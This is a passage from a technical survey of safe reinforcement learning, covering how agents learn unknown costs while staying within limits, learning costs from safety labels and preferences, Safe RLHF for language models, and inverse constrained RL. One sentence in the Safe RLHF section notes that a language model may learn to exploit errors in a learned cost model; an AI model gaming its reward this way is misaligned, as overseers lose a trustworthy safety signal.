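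The opposite can happen when an agent learns from simulated experience. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains policies on episodes generated by a learned model, which also predicts the cost, and sets the multiplier from the cost of real episodes. If the model has not learned about a rare unsafe event, it predicts a cost of zero for both safe and unsafe actions. Violations in real episodes raise the multiplier, but it multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the penalty does not discourage unsafe actions until the model learns from the new records. When the records contain no violations, information about which actions are unsafe has to come from another source, such as the written description of the constraint that *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses.

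## Can an agent learn the cost without ever exceeding the limit?

An agent can learn an unknown cost without exceeding the limit only if it starts with two kinds of knowledge. It must know at least one safe action, because otherwise it has to find the unsafe actions by taking them. It also needs a rule for inferring the costs of other actions from readings at safe ones.

### Why a safe learner needs a head start

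*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies an agent that takes one action per round and must stay within the limit every round. The agent doesn't know the cost function, but it has a set of candidates that includes the true one. The set may be infinite, such as the set of all linear functions. After each action, the agent can request a noisy reading of that action's cost.

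The agent can be sure an action is safe only if the action's cost is within the limit under every candidate that still fits the data. If every action exceeds the limit under at least one candidate before the first round, the agent cannot justify any first action. It also cannot rule out any candidates, because it gets readings only by acting. Sridharan and Yoo therefore give the agent a starting set of safe actions.

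Even with a safe starting set, the agent can get stuck. Suppose a server room has two fan settings, full speed and 70 per cent, and the limit on the mean cost is 1. Two candidate cost functions remain. Both give a cost of 0.2 at full speed, but at 70 per cent one gives 0.6 and the other 1.4. Even after a year at full speed, the agent's readings will fit both candidates equally well. By the cube rule for fan power, the slower setting uses about 34 per cent of full power, so if it is safe, the agent wastes the other 66 per cent in every round.

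Sridharan and Yoo prove this in general. Suppose that even exact knowledge of the costs in the starting set would not prove any other action safe, and that every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least c*. Then any algorithm that keeps to the limit in every round with high probability has, after T rounds,

$$\text{regret} \ge c^* T$$

A better algorithm would not help, because the agent cannot justify any other action. The agent is similarly stuck when the cost is a weighted sum of the parts of an action, the weights are unknown, and the only known safe action sets every part to zero. That action has zero cost whatever the weights are, so its cost readings contain only noise.

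These results concern separate rounds, and Sridharan and Yoo leave problems with changing states to future work. Adding states does not remove the difficulty in general, because a single round is already a CMDP with one state and one step. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, credit Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) with showing that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot both stay safe and approach the best safe reward, even in one-state problems.

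The difficulty largely disappears if the agent only has to keep its average cost within the limit over many rounds. Sridharan and Yoo show that it can then plan with optimistic estimates, as OptCMDP does, without any special condition on the starting set.

### Optimistic and pessimistic sets

In the algorithm of Sridharan and Yoo, the agent discards candidates that fit its readings too poorly. If F is the set of remaining candidates and ξ is the limit, it computes two sets of actions:

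$$O = \{a : \min_{f \in F} f(a) \le \xi\}, \qquad P = \{a : \max_{f \in F} f(a) \le \xi\}$$

The optimistic set O contains every action that is safe under at least one remaining candidate, while the pessimistic set P contains those safe under all of them. With high probability, every action in P is truly safe and every truly safe action is in O. In the server room, O contains both fan settings and P contains only full speed.

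The agent may only take actions in P, although the best safe action may lie outside it. The algorithm therefore picks a promising action from O and then replaces it with one from P. With linear costs, it shrinks the promising action towards zero until it falls inside P. If the first choice is 8 and P extends to 5, the agent takes 5. This earns part of the reward and also gives information about the cost of 8, because the same weights determine both costs. P grows as the estimates improve.

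If the actions form a finite list, there may be no intermediate actions between a safe one and a promising one. For this case, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidates differ by at least some minimum amount on an action in the starting set. The agent repeatedly takes the safe action on which the remaining candidates disagree most, until only one candidate is left. The two-speed room doesn't meet this condition because its candidates agree at full speed.

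In the linear case, the regret bound is proportional to √T and inversely proportional to the radius of the starting set. These results all depend on the true function being among the candidates. If it isn't, an action may be unsafe even if every remaining candidate predicts that it is safe.

### How a safe set grows

An agent can also extend its safe set if it knows how fast the cost can change. Suppose a robot moves along a line with a cost limit of 0.5, and its mean cost changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. It starts at position 0, which it knows to be safe, and measures a cost of 0.2. The cost at position x is then at most 0.2 + 0.1x, so every position up to 3 is safe. The robot moves to position 3 and measures a cost of 0.3. The new upper bound is 0.3 + 0.1(x − 3), so every position up to 5 is safe.

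The set grew because the cost had risen by only 0.1 over three units, less than the 0.3 the assumption allowed. If the robot had measured 0.5 at position 3, it could have gone no further. Noise also slows the growth, because the robot has to use the highest plausible cost instead of the average reading. If its readings at position 0 show only that the mean cost is at most 0.25, it can go only as far as position 2.5.

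The robot can never reach some safe positions. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit between positions 6 and 8 and is low again from position 9. The upper bound rises with distance, so it crosses the limit before the robot can confirm that any position on the far side is safe. If the best position is at 10, the robot never finds it and loses a fixed amount of reward in every round, as in the two-speed room.

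As with the engineer's figure for fan speed, a wrong rate can lead the robot over the limit, but small steps give some protection. If the true maximum rate is 0.2 per unit, a robot that goes to position 1 first and measures 0.4 learns that the cost has risen by 0.2 in one unit while still within the limit. A robot that goes straight to position 3, where the cost could be 0.8, gets no such warning. Small steps don't help if the cost jumps, as it does at the edge of a cliff.

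### Exploring with a way back

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, usually chosen so that nearby points have similar values. Given some readings, it predicts the cost at every other point, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the readings. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use one to decide where a rover may go. Their safety measure has to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. In terms of cost, a state s counts as safe if

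$$\mu(s) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s) \le \xi$$

where μ is the predicted cost, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the degree of caution. With β = 2 and a limit of 0.5, a predicted cost of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08 has an upper bound of 0.46, so the state is safe. With a standard deviation of 0.15 the bound is 0.56, and the rover has to collect more readings nearby before it can enter. The version with a proof also uses a known maximum rate of change, as the robot on the line did.

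A state can be within the limit but impossible to leave safely. For example, a rover may roll down into a crater where every way out is too steep. The algorithm, SafeMDP, therefore adds a state to its safe set only if the rover can also reach it from the current set and return to that set through safe states. It then repeats four steps.

1. It finds all the states that meet these conditions.
2. Among them, it selects those where a favourable reading could prove another state safe.
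3. It sends the rover to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path.
4. It takes a reading, updates the predictions and starts again, until little uncertainty remains at the selected states.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on real terrain data from Mars, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 cm per metre. The limit did not apply downhill, so a rover that had dropped 50 cm in one move could not go back the same way. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A version without the return check quickly got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version ignored the slope limit, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version without the second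 step stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The theorem behind SafeMDP is stronger than the test. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen tolerance. To achieve this, β has to be at least

$$300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where t is the number of readings and γ_t measures how much they can reveal about the cost function. If γ_t is 1 and δ is 0.05, this is already about 8,000 at the first reading, and the safety margin is about 90 standard deviations. The experiment used β = 2, or 1.4 standard deviations, and aimed for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. These aims are very different. If each of 525 iterations carried an independent 1 per cent risk of an unsafe move, only about one run in 200 would avoid them all.

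The Gaussian process in the test assumed that heights vary smoothly over distances of about 14.5 metres, a value that Turchetta and colleagues had tuned. A ditch one metre wide would break this assumption. If the readings on both sides were level, the model would predict level ground between them with a small standard deviation, so the rover could drive into the ditch.

SafeMDP only explores, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward that the agent also has to learn. The agent first expands the safe region and then looks for the most reward inside it. A variant ends the first stage early to save time. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and its final policy is close to optimal. The agent also keeps an optimistic safe region, and any state outside it is unsafe with high probability.

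Both methods assume that each action always leads to the same next state. In a cooling plant, the next state also depends on the weather and the server load, so a guaranteed way back would have to work for every plausible change in them.

### Linear costs and the actions in between

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* allows random transitions and limits the mean cost at every step. Its algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, describes each state-action pair by a list of known numbers called features. The mean cost is a weighted sum of these features, and the agent has to learn the weights. Rewards and transition probabilities have a similar linear form. In every state, the agent knows one safe action and its cost, which is strictly below the limit.

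Suppose there are two features and the limit is 0.5. The known safe action has features (1, 0) and a cost of 0.2, so the first weight is 0.2. The agent knows only that the second weight is at most 0.7. It cannot yet take an action with features (0, 1), which might cost 0.7. It can take one with features (0.4, 0.6), because the cost is at most

$$0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.5$$

The agent learns more about the second weight from each reading there. Once the upper bound on that weight falls to 0.5, the agent can safely take the action (0, 1).

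This works only if an action with features (0.4, 0.6) exists. SLUCB-QVI therefore requires a star-convex set, meaning that every point on the line between the safe action's features and any other action's features also belongs to some action. The paper gives an example with only two actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are safe and the second gives a higher reward, but the agent repeats the first forever because readings from the first carry no information about the second weight. Fan speeds can meet the requirement because they vary continuously, unlike a chiller that is either on or off.

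The margin between the safe action's cost and the limit also matters. Compared with a similar algorithm that ignores safety, the regret bound grows roughly by the factor

$$\kappa = \frac{2H}{\xi - c_0} + 1$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode and c₀ is the cost of the safe action. If the margin differs between states or steps, the smallest one counts. With ten steps and a limit of 0.5, κ is about 68 if the safe action costs 0.2 and 201 if it costs 0.4. If the agent doesn't know c₀, it can measure it by repeating the safe action. For a margin of 0.3 and a plan of 10,000 episodes, this takes between about 1,600 and 6,600 repetitions for each state and step.

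A randomised version, RSLUCB-QVI, does not need star-convexity, but it weakens the constraint by limiting only the expected cost over the random choice of action. In the example, it could take the action (0, 1) with probability 0.6 and the known safe action otherwise, because the expected cost would be at most 0.5. If the true cost of (0, 1) is 0.7, the agent exceeds 0.5 in 60 per cent of its steps, and this still counts as zero violation.

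In simulations with 10,000 episodes of three steps each, SLUCB-QVI never violated the constraint, while an algorithm that subtracted a penalty for cost from the reward did. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations but also the reward. The simulated costs were linear by construction, so these results do not show what happens when costs are not linear. In a real room, the temperature might rise slowly as the fans slow down and then sharply once hot air starts to flow back into the aisle. A straight line fitted to readings at moderate speeds would then underestimate the cost at low speeds, no matter how many of those readings the agent collected.

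### Starting from a safe policy

When the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, an agent can naturally start from a whole policy that is known to be safe. Such a policy is often available, since many plants already run on a cautious controller. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm for this case. It needs a policy whose expected total cost is known and strictly below the limit. It doesn't need smooth or linear costs, because it keeps a separate estimate for every entry in a finite table.

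Before each episode, the agent makes an optimistic estimate of every reward and a pessimistic estimate of every cost. It then uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. At first, there may be no such policy, so the agent runs the safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. For example, if the limit is 6 per episode and the safe policy costs 3, the midpoint is 4.5.

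This can take an extremely long time. The agent must also allow for errors in its estimated transition probabilities, so it adds 1 + HS times the usual confidence radius to each cost estimate, where H is the number of steps and S is the number of states. In the room with 20 load levels and ten steps, the factor is 201. Even if the load never changed, the agent would need about 60 million episodes of fifty minutes each, or nearly 6,000 years, before it could try anything but the safe policy. The result proves that safe learning is possible in principle, but the constants make the method far too cautious for a plant.

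Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need to know the safe policy's cost. Their algorithm CSTRL-UC first runs that policy repeatedly and averages the total cost of whole episodes. It stops once the measured margin below the limit is at least three times the confidence radius. With high probability and one constraint on the total, the number of episodes this takes is at most

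$$1 + \frac{8H^2 \ln(4T/\delta)}{\varrho^2}$$

where T is the planned number of episodes and ϱ is the true margin. With ten steps, a margin of 3, 10,000 planned episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,210 episodes, or six weeks. If the margin were only 1, the bound would exceed the 10,000 planned episodes, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

After this phase, the agent tries new policies without first proving them safe. Before each episode, it makes a random choice between the safe policy and a new one. If the new policy might cost as much as U, and the safe policy costs at most g, the agent chooses the safe policy with probability

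$$\psi = \frac{U - \xi}{U - g}$$

Suppose the measured average is 3 and the confidence radius is 1, so g is 4. The first new policy picks its actions at random and could cost as much as 10, the highest possible total. With a limit of 6, ψ is 4/6. The agent therefore acts at random in a third of its episodes, and the expected cost is at most (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 10 = 6. This is how CSTRL-UC avoids the long wait in OptPess-LP. Formally, both methods limit the same kind of quantity, since the policies in OptPess-LP may be random too. But an operator told that every policy meets the limit may not expect random fan settings in a third of episodes.

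Both methods rely on the safe policy being safe. A controller that was safe in winter may overheat the room in summer, and the agent falls back on this controller when the agent is most uncertain. CSTRL-UC partly checks for this, because it never finds the required margin if the policy is over the limit. However, its stopping rule then keeps the unsafe policy running for the whole experiment, so an engineer would have to look at the records and intervene.

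The size of the margin matters for any method of this kind. Stradi and colleagues, who also mix a known safe policy with an exploratory one, prove that if an algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than √T, its regret must depend on the largest margin any policy can achieve. If no safe policy is known, variants by Liu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues keep total violation below a constant however long the agent runs. In the variant by Liu and colleagues, episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it when violations are totaled.

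### What "zero violation" promises

These guarantees differ in what stays within the limit.

| Method | What stays within the limit |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | The cost of every state the agent enters |
| SLUCB-QVI | The mean cost of every action the agent takes |
| RSLUCB-QVI | The mean cost at each step, averaged over the random choice of action |
| OptPess-LP | The expected total cost of each episode |
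| CSTRL-UC | The expected total cost of each episode, averaged over the choice between two policies |

The last three methods guarantee safety only in expectation, so a single step or episode can exceed the limit. SafeMDP and SLUCB-QVI apply the limit to each choice the agent makes rather than to an average over its choices. However, SLUCB-QVI limits only the mean cost of each choice, so a single noisy outcome can still exceed the limit.

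All five guarantees hold only with high probability. If 100 plants independently ran the same algorithm with an overall failure probability δ of 0.05, the guarantee would hold for the whole run at about 95 or more of them. The theorems do not limit how badly the others could fail. Reducing δ has a fairly small effect on the bounds, because it usually appears inside a logarithm. In the CSTRL-UC example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 lengthens the bound on the first phase by only about a third. But δ covers only the risk of misleading readings. Choosing a smaller δ does not reduce the risk that the cost is not linear, that the ground is not smooth or that the policy assumed to be safe is unsafe.

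### Asking for labels between episodes

An agent can be certain of staying safe only if the information it receives has no noise. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) achieve this certainty by having a person label actions as safe or unsafe. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs or drive over electrical cords. Between episodes, the robot can ask about any action in any state it has visited, including actions it has not tried. Each label applies to a single state-action pair, not a whole trajectory.

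This relaxes the observed-cost setting considerably, because the robot doesn't have to fall for a person to judge that driving forward at the top of the stairs would be unsafe. A temperature sensor can only measure the effect of a fan speed after the agent has tried it.

The algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety rules and a policy known to be safe, such as staying still. It discards every rule that contradicts a label. The region of disagreement for an action is the set of states where the remaining rules disagree about whether that action is safe. Suppose driving forward is safe whenever the robot is more than some unknown distance from the stairs, and a person has labelled it safe at 100 cm and unsafe at 20 cm. The boundary could be anywhere in between, so the region of disagreement runs from 20 to 100 cm. A label of "safe" at 60 cm would halve the region.

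The robot can ask about 60 cm only after it has been there, and it may take only actions that are safe under every remaining rule. SABRE therefore searches for uncertain states in rounds.

1. It fixes the set of policies that the current labels prove safe.
2. It ignores the cleaning task and gives the robot a reward of 1 for each visit to a state in the region of disagreement. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the best policy for this reward within the safe set.
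3. The robot runs that policy for a batch of episodes, and a person labels every uncertain action in the states it visited.
4. After repeating the second and third steps several times, SABRE updates the set of safe policies and begins a new round.

The proof uses as many rounds as an episode has steps. Roughly, the first round determines which first actions are safe, the second round determines which second actions are safe, and so on. At the end, SABRE trains a policy for the actual task using only actions it has proved safe. A simpler method would let the robot clean as usual and ask for a label whenever it was unsure. Bennett and colleagues point out that nothing would guide the robot towards the uncertain states, which makes it hard to prove how quickly the uncertainty would shrink.

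An agent can infer less about unvisited states from safety labels than from numeric scores. Suppose the robot's danger score rises linearly as it approaches the stairs, and the limit is 0.5. If the robot measured 0.1 at 100 cm and 0.2 at 80 cm, it could extend the line and find that the score reaches 0.5 at 20 cm. Two labels of "safe" at the same places would show only that the boundary is closer than 80 cm. Under a linear rule, labels can show that the states between two safe ones are also safe, but not how far the safe region extends beyond them. In an illustration by Bennett and colleagues, even noisy numbers leave a far smaller region of disagreement than perfect labels do.

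SABRE partly makes up for this by requesting few labels. Its bound on the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss of reward, while its bound on the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the episode bound at least tenfold but only about doubles the label bound. In a small simulated problem with four actions and five steps per episode, SABRE ran for 7,000 episodes and requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. It took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy. A standard algorithm without safety constraints reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions during training.

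SABRE acts only when every remaining rule agrees that the action is safe, and its theory assumes error-free labels, so its safety does not depend on luck as long as the true rule is among the candidates. Suppose a cord lies across the floor 150 cm from the stairs, but every candidate rule depends only on the distance to the stairs. A label of "safe" at 100 cm then implies that every greater distance is safe, and the robot drives over the cord without asking. A labelling mistake can do similar harm. If someone labels driving forward at 10 cm as safe when it isn't, SABRE permanently discards the true rule. Bennett and colleagues call the need for a correct set of rules and a known safe policy a major limitation of their work.

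## What can an agent learn from when no cost is reported at each step?

SABRE needs individual state-action pairs labelled safe or unsafe, which is a lot of detail to ask of a person. Someone watching a robot may notice only that a run went wrong somewhere, or that one run was safer than another. An agent can also learn a cost from these judgements, from recordings of safe behaviour, or from a written rule. It has to assume more when the source is less like a cost reading at each step.

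### One label for a whole run

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, introduce Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator, either a person or a program, watches a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one run) and labels each segment of it. A segment can be anything from one step to the whole trajectory, and the evaluator labels it "unsafe" if it contains at least one unsafe step. RLSF assumes that every step costs either 0 or 1 and that the agent knows the cost limit.

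An "unsafe" label does not identify the step at fault. One could give every state-action pair a probability of being safe and multiply these probabilities to predict the label of the segment. But if each of 500 steps has a probability of 0.98, the product is about 0.00004, and training on such tiny numbers is unstable. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the single steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate approaches

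$$p(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts are the pair's appearances in safe and unsafe segments. The pair gets a cost of 1 if p is below 0.5.

Suppose a robot passes through a doorway in 30 safe runs and 10 unsafe ones. Then p, the share of those runs that were safe, is 0.75, and RLSF correctly gives the doorway a cost of 0. A hazard zone appears only in unsafe runs, so its p is 0 and its cost is 1. A harmless ledge next to the hazard appears in 5 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. Its p is 0.2, so RLSF wrongly gives it a cost of 1.

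If the labels are correct and cover every pair, all the errors are of this cautious kind, because an unsafe pair cannot appear in a safe segment. A policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost. But the agent may never discover that the ledge is harmless, because it avoids the ledge and so collects no more safe runs that include it. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop is one reason agents that discarded old labels became too conservative.

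To save labels, RLSF requests them only for novel trajectories. It gives each state a short binary code that records which side of several random planes the state lies on, so similar states usually share a code. A state is novel if its code has not yet appeared in a labelled trajectory, and a trajectory is novel if it contains at least a set number of novel states. Requests become rarer as the agent encounters fewer new states. With about 2,000 labelled trajectories per method, this selection worked better than choosing trajectories at random or choosing those with the most uncertain classifier predictions. But familiar states don't trigger further requests, even if the classifier still gets them wrong.

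On 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80 per cent or more of the reward of the best PPO-Lagrangian run trained with the true cost. Seven of the tasks had a cost limit of zero. For these, the evaluator labelled whole trajectories of 500 or 1,000 steps, and about 650 to 4,200 labels per task were enough. The Goal and Push tasks needed a label for every step, because the robot touches obstacles too briefly for a long segment to show which step was at fault. On Point Goal, RLSF used about 7.9 million labels, one for each step of about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps. Driving tasks also needed single-step labels, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that almost every longer segment would have contained a violation.

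A learned cost can be used to train another robot without new labels. Chirra and colleagues trained Doggo, a harder-to-control robot, with the cost learned from the Point robot. On the Goal task, where the cost limit was 40, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 41 when trained with the true cost.

### When the limit is hidden too

RLSF still requires a known cost limit. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement. Its agent receives one label per trajectory, which is "safe" if the total cost stayed within the limit. The agent is not given the costs or the limit.

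They first tried to learn both directly, estimating the probability that a trajectory is safe as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\left(b - \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where b is the learned budget. The labels do not determine b and c separately. Suppose every trajectory has ten steps and one of them has a total cost of 5 against a budget of 6. If the model adds 1 to the cost of every step and 10 to the budget, the total becomes 15 against 16. The margin is still 1, so the prediction is the same, about 0.73.

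Their main method, TraCeS, avoids the separate budget. It estimates P_t, the probability that the trajectory is still safe after t steps, and scores each step by the ratio

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_0 = 1$$

Multiplying the scores of all the steps gives the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. If the estimate is 0.96 after eight steps and 0.32 after nine, the ninth step has a score of one third and accounts for most of the estimated risk. The negative logarithm of each score serves as that step's cost, which is about 1.10 for the ninth step. These costs add up over a trajectory, so PPO-Lagrangian can use them as usual. To keep at least 90 per cent of trajectories safe, Low and Kumar limit the average total cost to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is less than a tenth of the ninth step's cost.

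TraCeS also assumes that the probability of being safe never rises, which holds if costs are never negative. Its scores depend on the history, so the policy receives a learned summary of the trajectory so far. TraCeS assigns most of the blame to the five steps after the true total cost passes the budget. It therefore learns which steps change whether the trajectory is judged safe. That is enough to train a policy, but it doesn't recover the true cost function, in which an early unsafe step has the same cost as a late one.

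The table shows average reward, with average true cost in brackets, on four of the tasks from Low and Kumar's experiments. The hidden budget was 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 41.9 (1.6) | 43.2 (16.2) |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 14.3 (33.8) | 17.4 (11.3) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,469 (0.5) | 2,373 (22.4) |
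| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,211 (24.1) |

TraCeS kept the average cost within the budget on all 12 tasks in the study, while the model with a separate budget failed on several. Low and Kumar had first trained TraCeS on existing records until it classified about 95 per cent of trajectories correctly, which gave it an advantage. In their experiments, as in those on RLSF, a script with access to the true cost supplied the labels. People make mistakes that the script did not, and a single wrong "safe" label would invalidate the reasoning behind RLSF's guarantee.

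### Which of two runs was safer?

People often find it easier to compare two things than to rate one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost from judgements about which of two trajectories is safer. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference in cost into a probability:

$$P(\text{1 judged safer than 2}) = \sigma(C_2 - C_1)$$

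If two trajectories have total costs of 1 and 3, the model predicts that people will prefer the first about 88 per cent of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 10 to the cost of every trajectory would not change it. An agent therefore cannot learn where the cost limit lies from comparisons alone.

The method therefore also needs each trajectory to be labeled safe or unsafe. It treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, and sets that trajectory's total learned cost to 0. Safe trajectories should then have totals at or below 0 and unsafe ones totals above it, so the agent learns the cost and the limit together.

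A learned cost model can rank and classify every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the true limit on the average cost is 20 and five trajectories cost 10, 12, 14, 16 and 100. Relative to the limit, these costs are −10, −8, −6, −4 and +80, which average +10.4, so the policy violates the constraint. If the model instead learns −10, −8, −6, −4 and +5, the order and signs are still correct, but the average is −4.6, so the agent would treat the policy as safe. Li and colleagues argue that such underestimates are common because one accident often leads to others, which gives real costs a long upper tail that the standard model fails to learn.

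Their remedy is a dead zone of width δ above the limit. In training, the learned cost of an unsafe trajectory has to exceed δ instead of 0. If that cost is 0.5, the standard model gives the trajectory a 62 per cent chance of being unsafe. With δ = 1 this falls to 38 per cent, so training raises the cost more strongly. Li and colleagues prove that this makes the upper tail heavier, but not that the tail then matches the true one. The labels can't be used to check the match, because the fifth trajectory gets the same label whether it cost 25 or 100. While the policy trains, the method adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share, which measures how often the agent exceeds the limit but not by how much.

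The dead zone still helped in practice. On a Goal task with a cost limit of 20, the method had an average reward of 23.4 and a cost of 18.5, close to PPO-Lagrangian's 23.5 and 20.7 with the true cost. The standard comparison model exceeded the limit, with a cost of 27.0. RLSF had a reward of only 5.8 and a cost of 8.2, although it had done well on Point Goal when it received a label for every step. Li and colleagues attribute its caution to learning costs from longer segments, an explanation that fits the ledge example.

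A dead zone of width 1 worked best, while a width of 2 made the agent too cautious. The researchers found this by comparing the learned costs with the true ones, which nobody could do in a real application. They also assumed that the human judgements contain no errors.

### Judgements of text

The most prominent use of learned costs is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The prompt acts as the state and the response as the action.

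A refusal can be harmless but useless, so asking only which response is better mixes two qualities. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) has annotators judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. They also label each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model. The language model then maximises expected reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps expected cost below a limit. As in the later work on robots, zero cost is defined by an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

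Dai and colleagues report that separating the two aims kept crowd workers from being confused by the tension between them, and that three rounds of training reduced harmful responses while improving performance. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also supports the separation, reporting that Llama-family models trained on two sets of judgements clearly outperformed those trained on a single preference.

A cost model trained on comparisons can misjudge harmless text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when annotators compare two harmless responses, the cost model still has to score one as worse. In two of its examples, the older cost model gave safe responses scores of 0.80 and 0.70, both in the unsafe range. The paper instead trains a classifier on labelled examples, and this classifier scored the same responses at 0.05 and 0.35. The objection is only partly fair in principle, since a worse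 score need not be an unsafe one and the safety labels should keep both responses below zero, but the examples suggest that the labels don't always do this in practice.

Two successors to Safe RLHF strengthen its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs, so very harmless responses cannot simply offset a harmful one.

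For its comparison with Safe RLHF, the same paper set that method's limit at −10 because the starting model's average cost was about 0. These units have no meaning outside that cost model, so an operator who knows what 27 °C means still can't tell how many harmful responses a limit of −10 allows.

Other work reduces the computation needed or handles more kinds of input. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) identifies the memory and computation needed to train Safe RLHF's three models as a drawback. The paper's method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward and cost as the language model generates text, without changing the model itself. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends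 Safe RLHF to models that process images as well as text.

Li and colleagues also tried their dead zone on a small language model with the Safe RLHF data, in a test they call preliminary. Another language model judged the results, giving it an 82 per cent win rate for harmlessness, against 77 per cent for Safe RLHF. In all these methods the cost is a prediction of human judgement, and a language model may learn to exploit errors in that prediction.

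### Inferring constraints from safe behaviour

An agent can infer an unlabelled constraint from an expert's behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the faster route, but a lion lives on it. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion takes the lower bridge. If it sees that an expert always takes the upper one, it can infer that something is wrong with the lower one. The agent knows the reward and sees the expert's trajectories, but it receives no costs or labels.

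Add a long detour as a third route and suppose the limit is zero. Each of these cost functions explains why the expert always takes the upper bridge:

| Route | Reward | Cost function A | Cost function B | Cost function C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bridge | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Upper bridge | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long detour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under all three, the upper bridge is the permitted route with the highest reward, so an agent cannot tell them apart from demonstrations, however many it sees. They differ once the situation changes. If a flood closes the upper bridge, an agent that has learned A takes the detour, while one that has learned B has no permitted route. If the operator raises the limit on the average cost to 1, A allows the lower bridge every time, but C allows it only once in 100 crossings.

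Anwar and colleagues look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. They assume that the expert chooses among permitted trajectories with a probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the total reward and β measures how reliably the expert picks the trajectory with the highest reward. With β = 1 and no constraints, the expert would take the upper bridge about 12 per cent of the time, and the probability of taking it ten times in a row would be about one in two billion. Forbidding the lower bridge raises these probabilities to 88 per cent and 28 per cent. Forbidding the detour as well raises both to 100 per cent, although nothing suggests that the detour is dangerous. The researchers therefore add a penalty that favours fewer constraints, which can lead the method to choose A in this example.

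Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept the ambiguity and try to recover every cost function that fits the expert's behavior. An action that would have earned more than the expert's must violate the constraint. The agent learns nothing from an action that would have earned less, so they leave it out of the smallest set of constraints. That rules out B but keeps both A and C.

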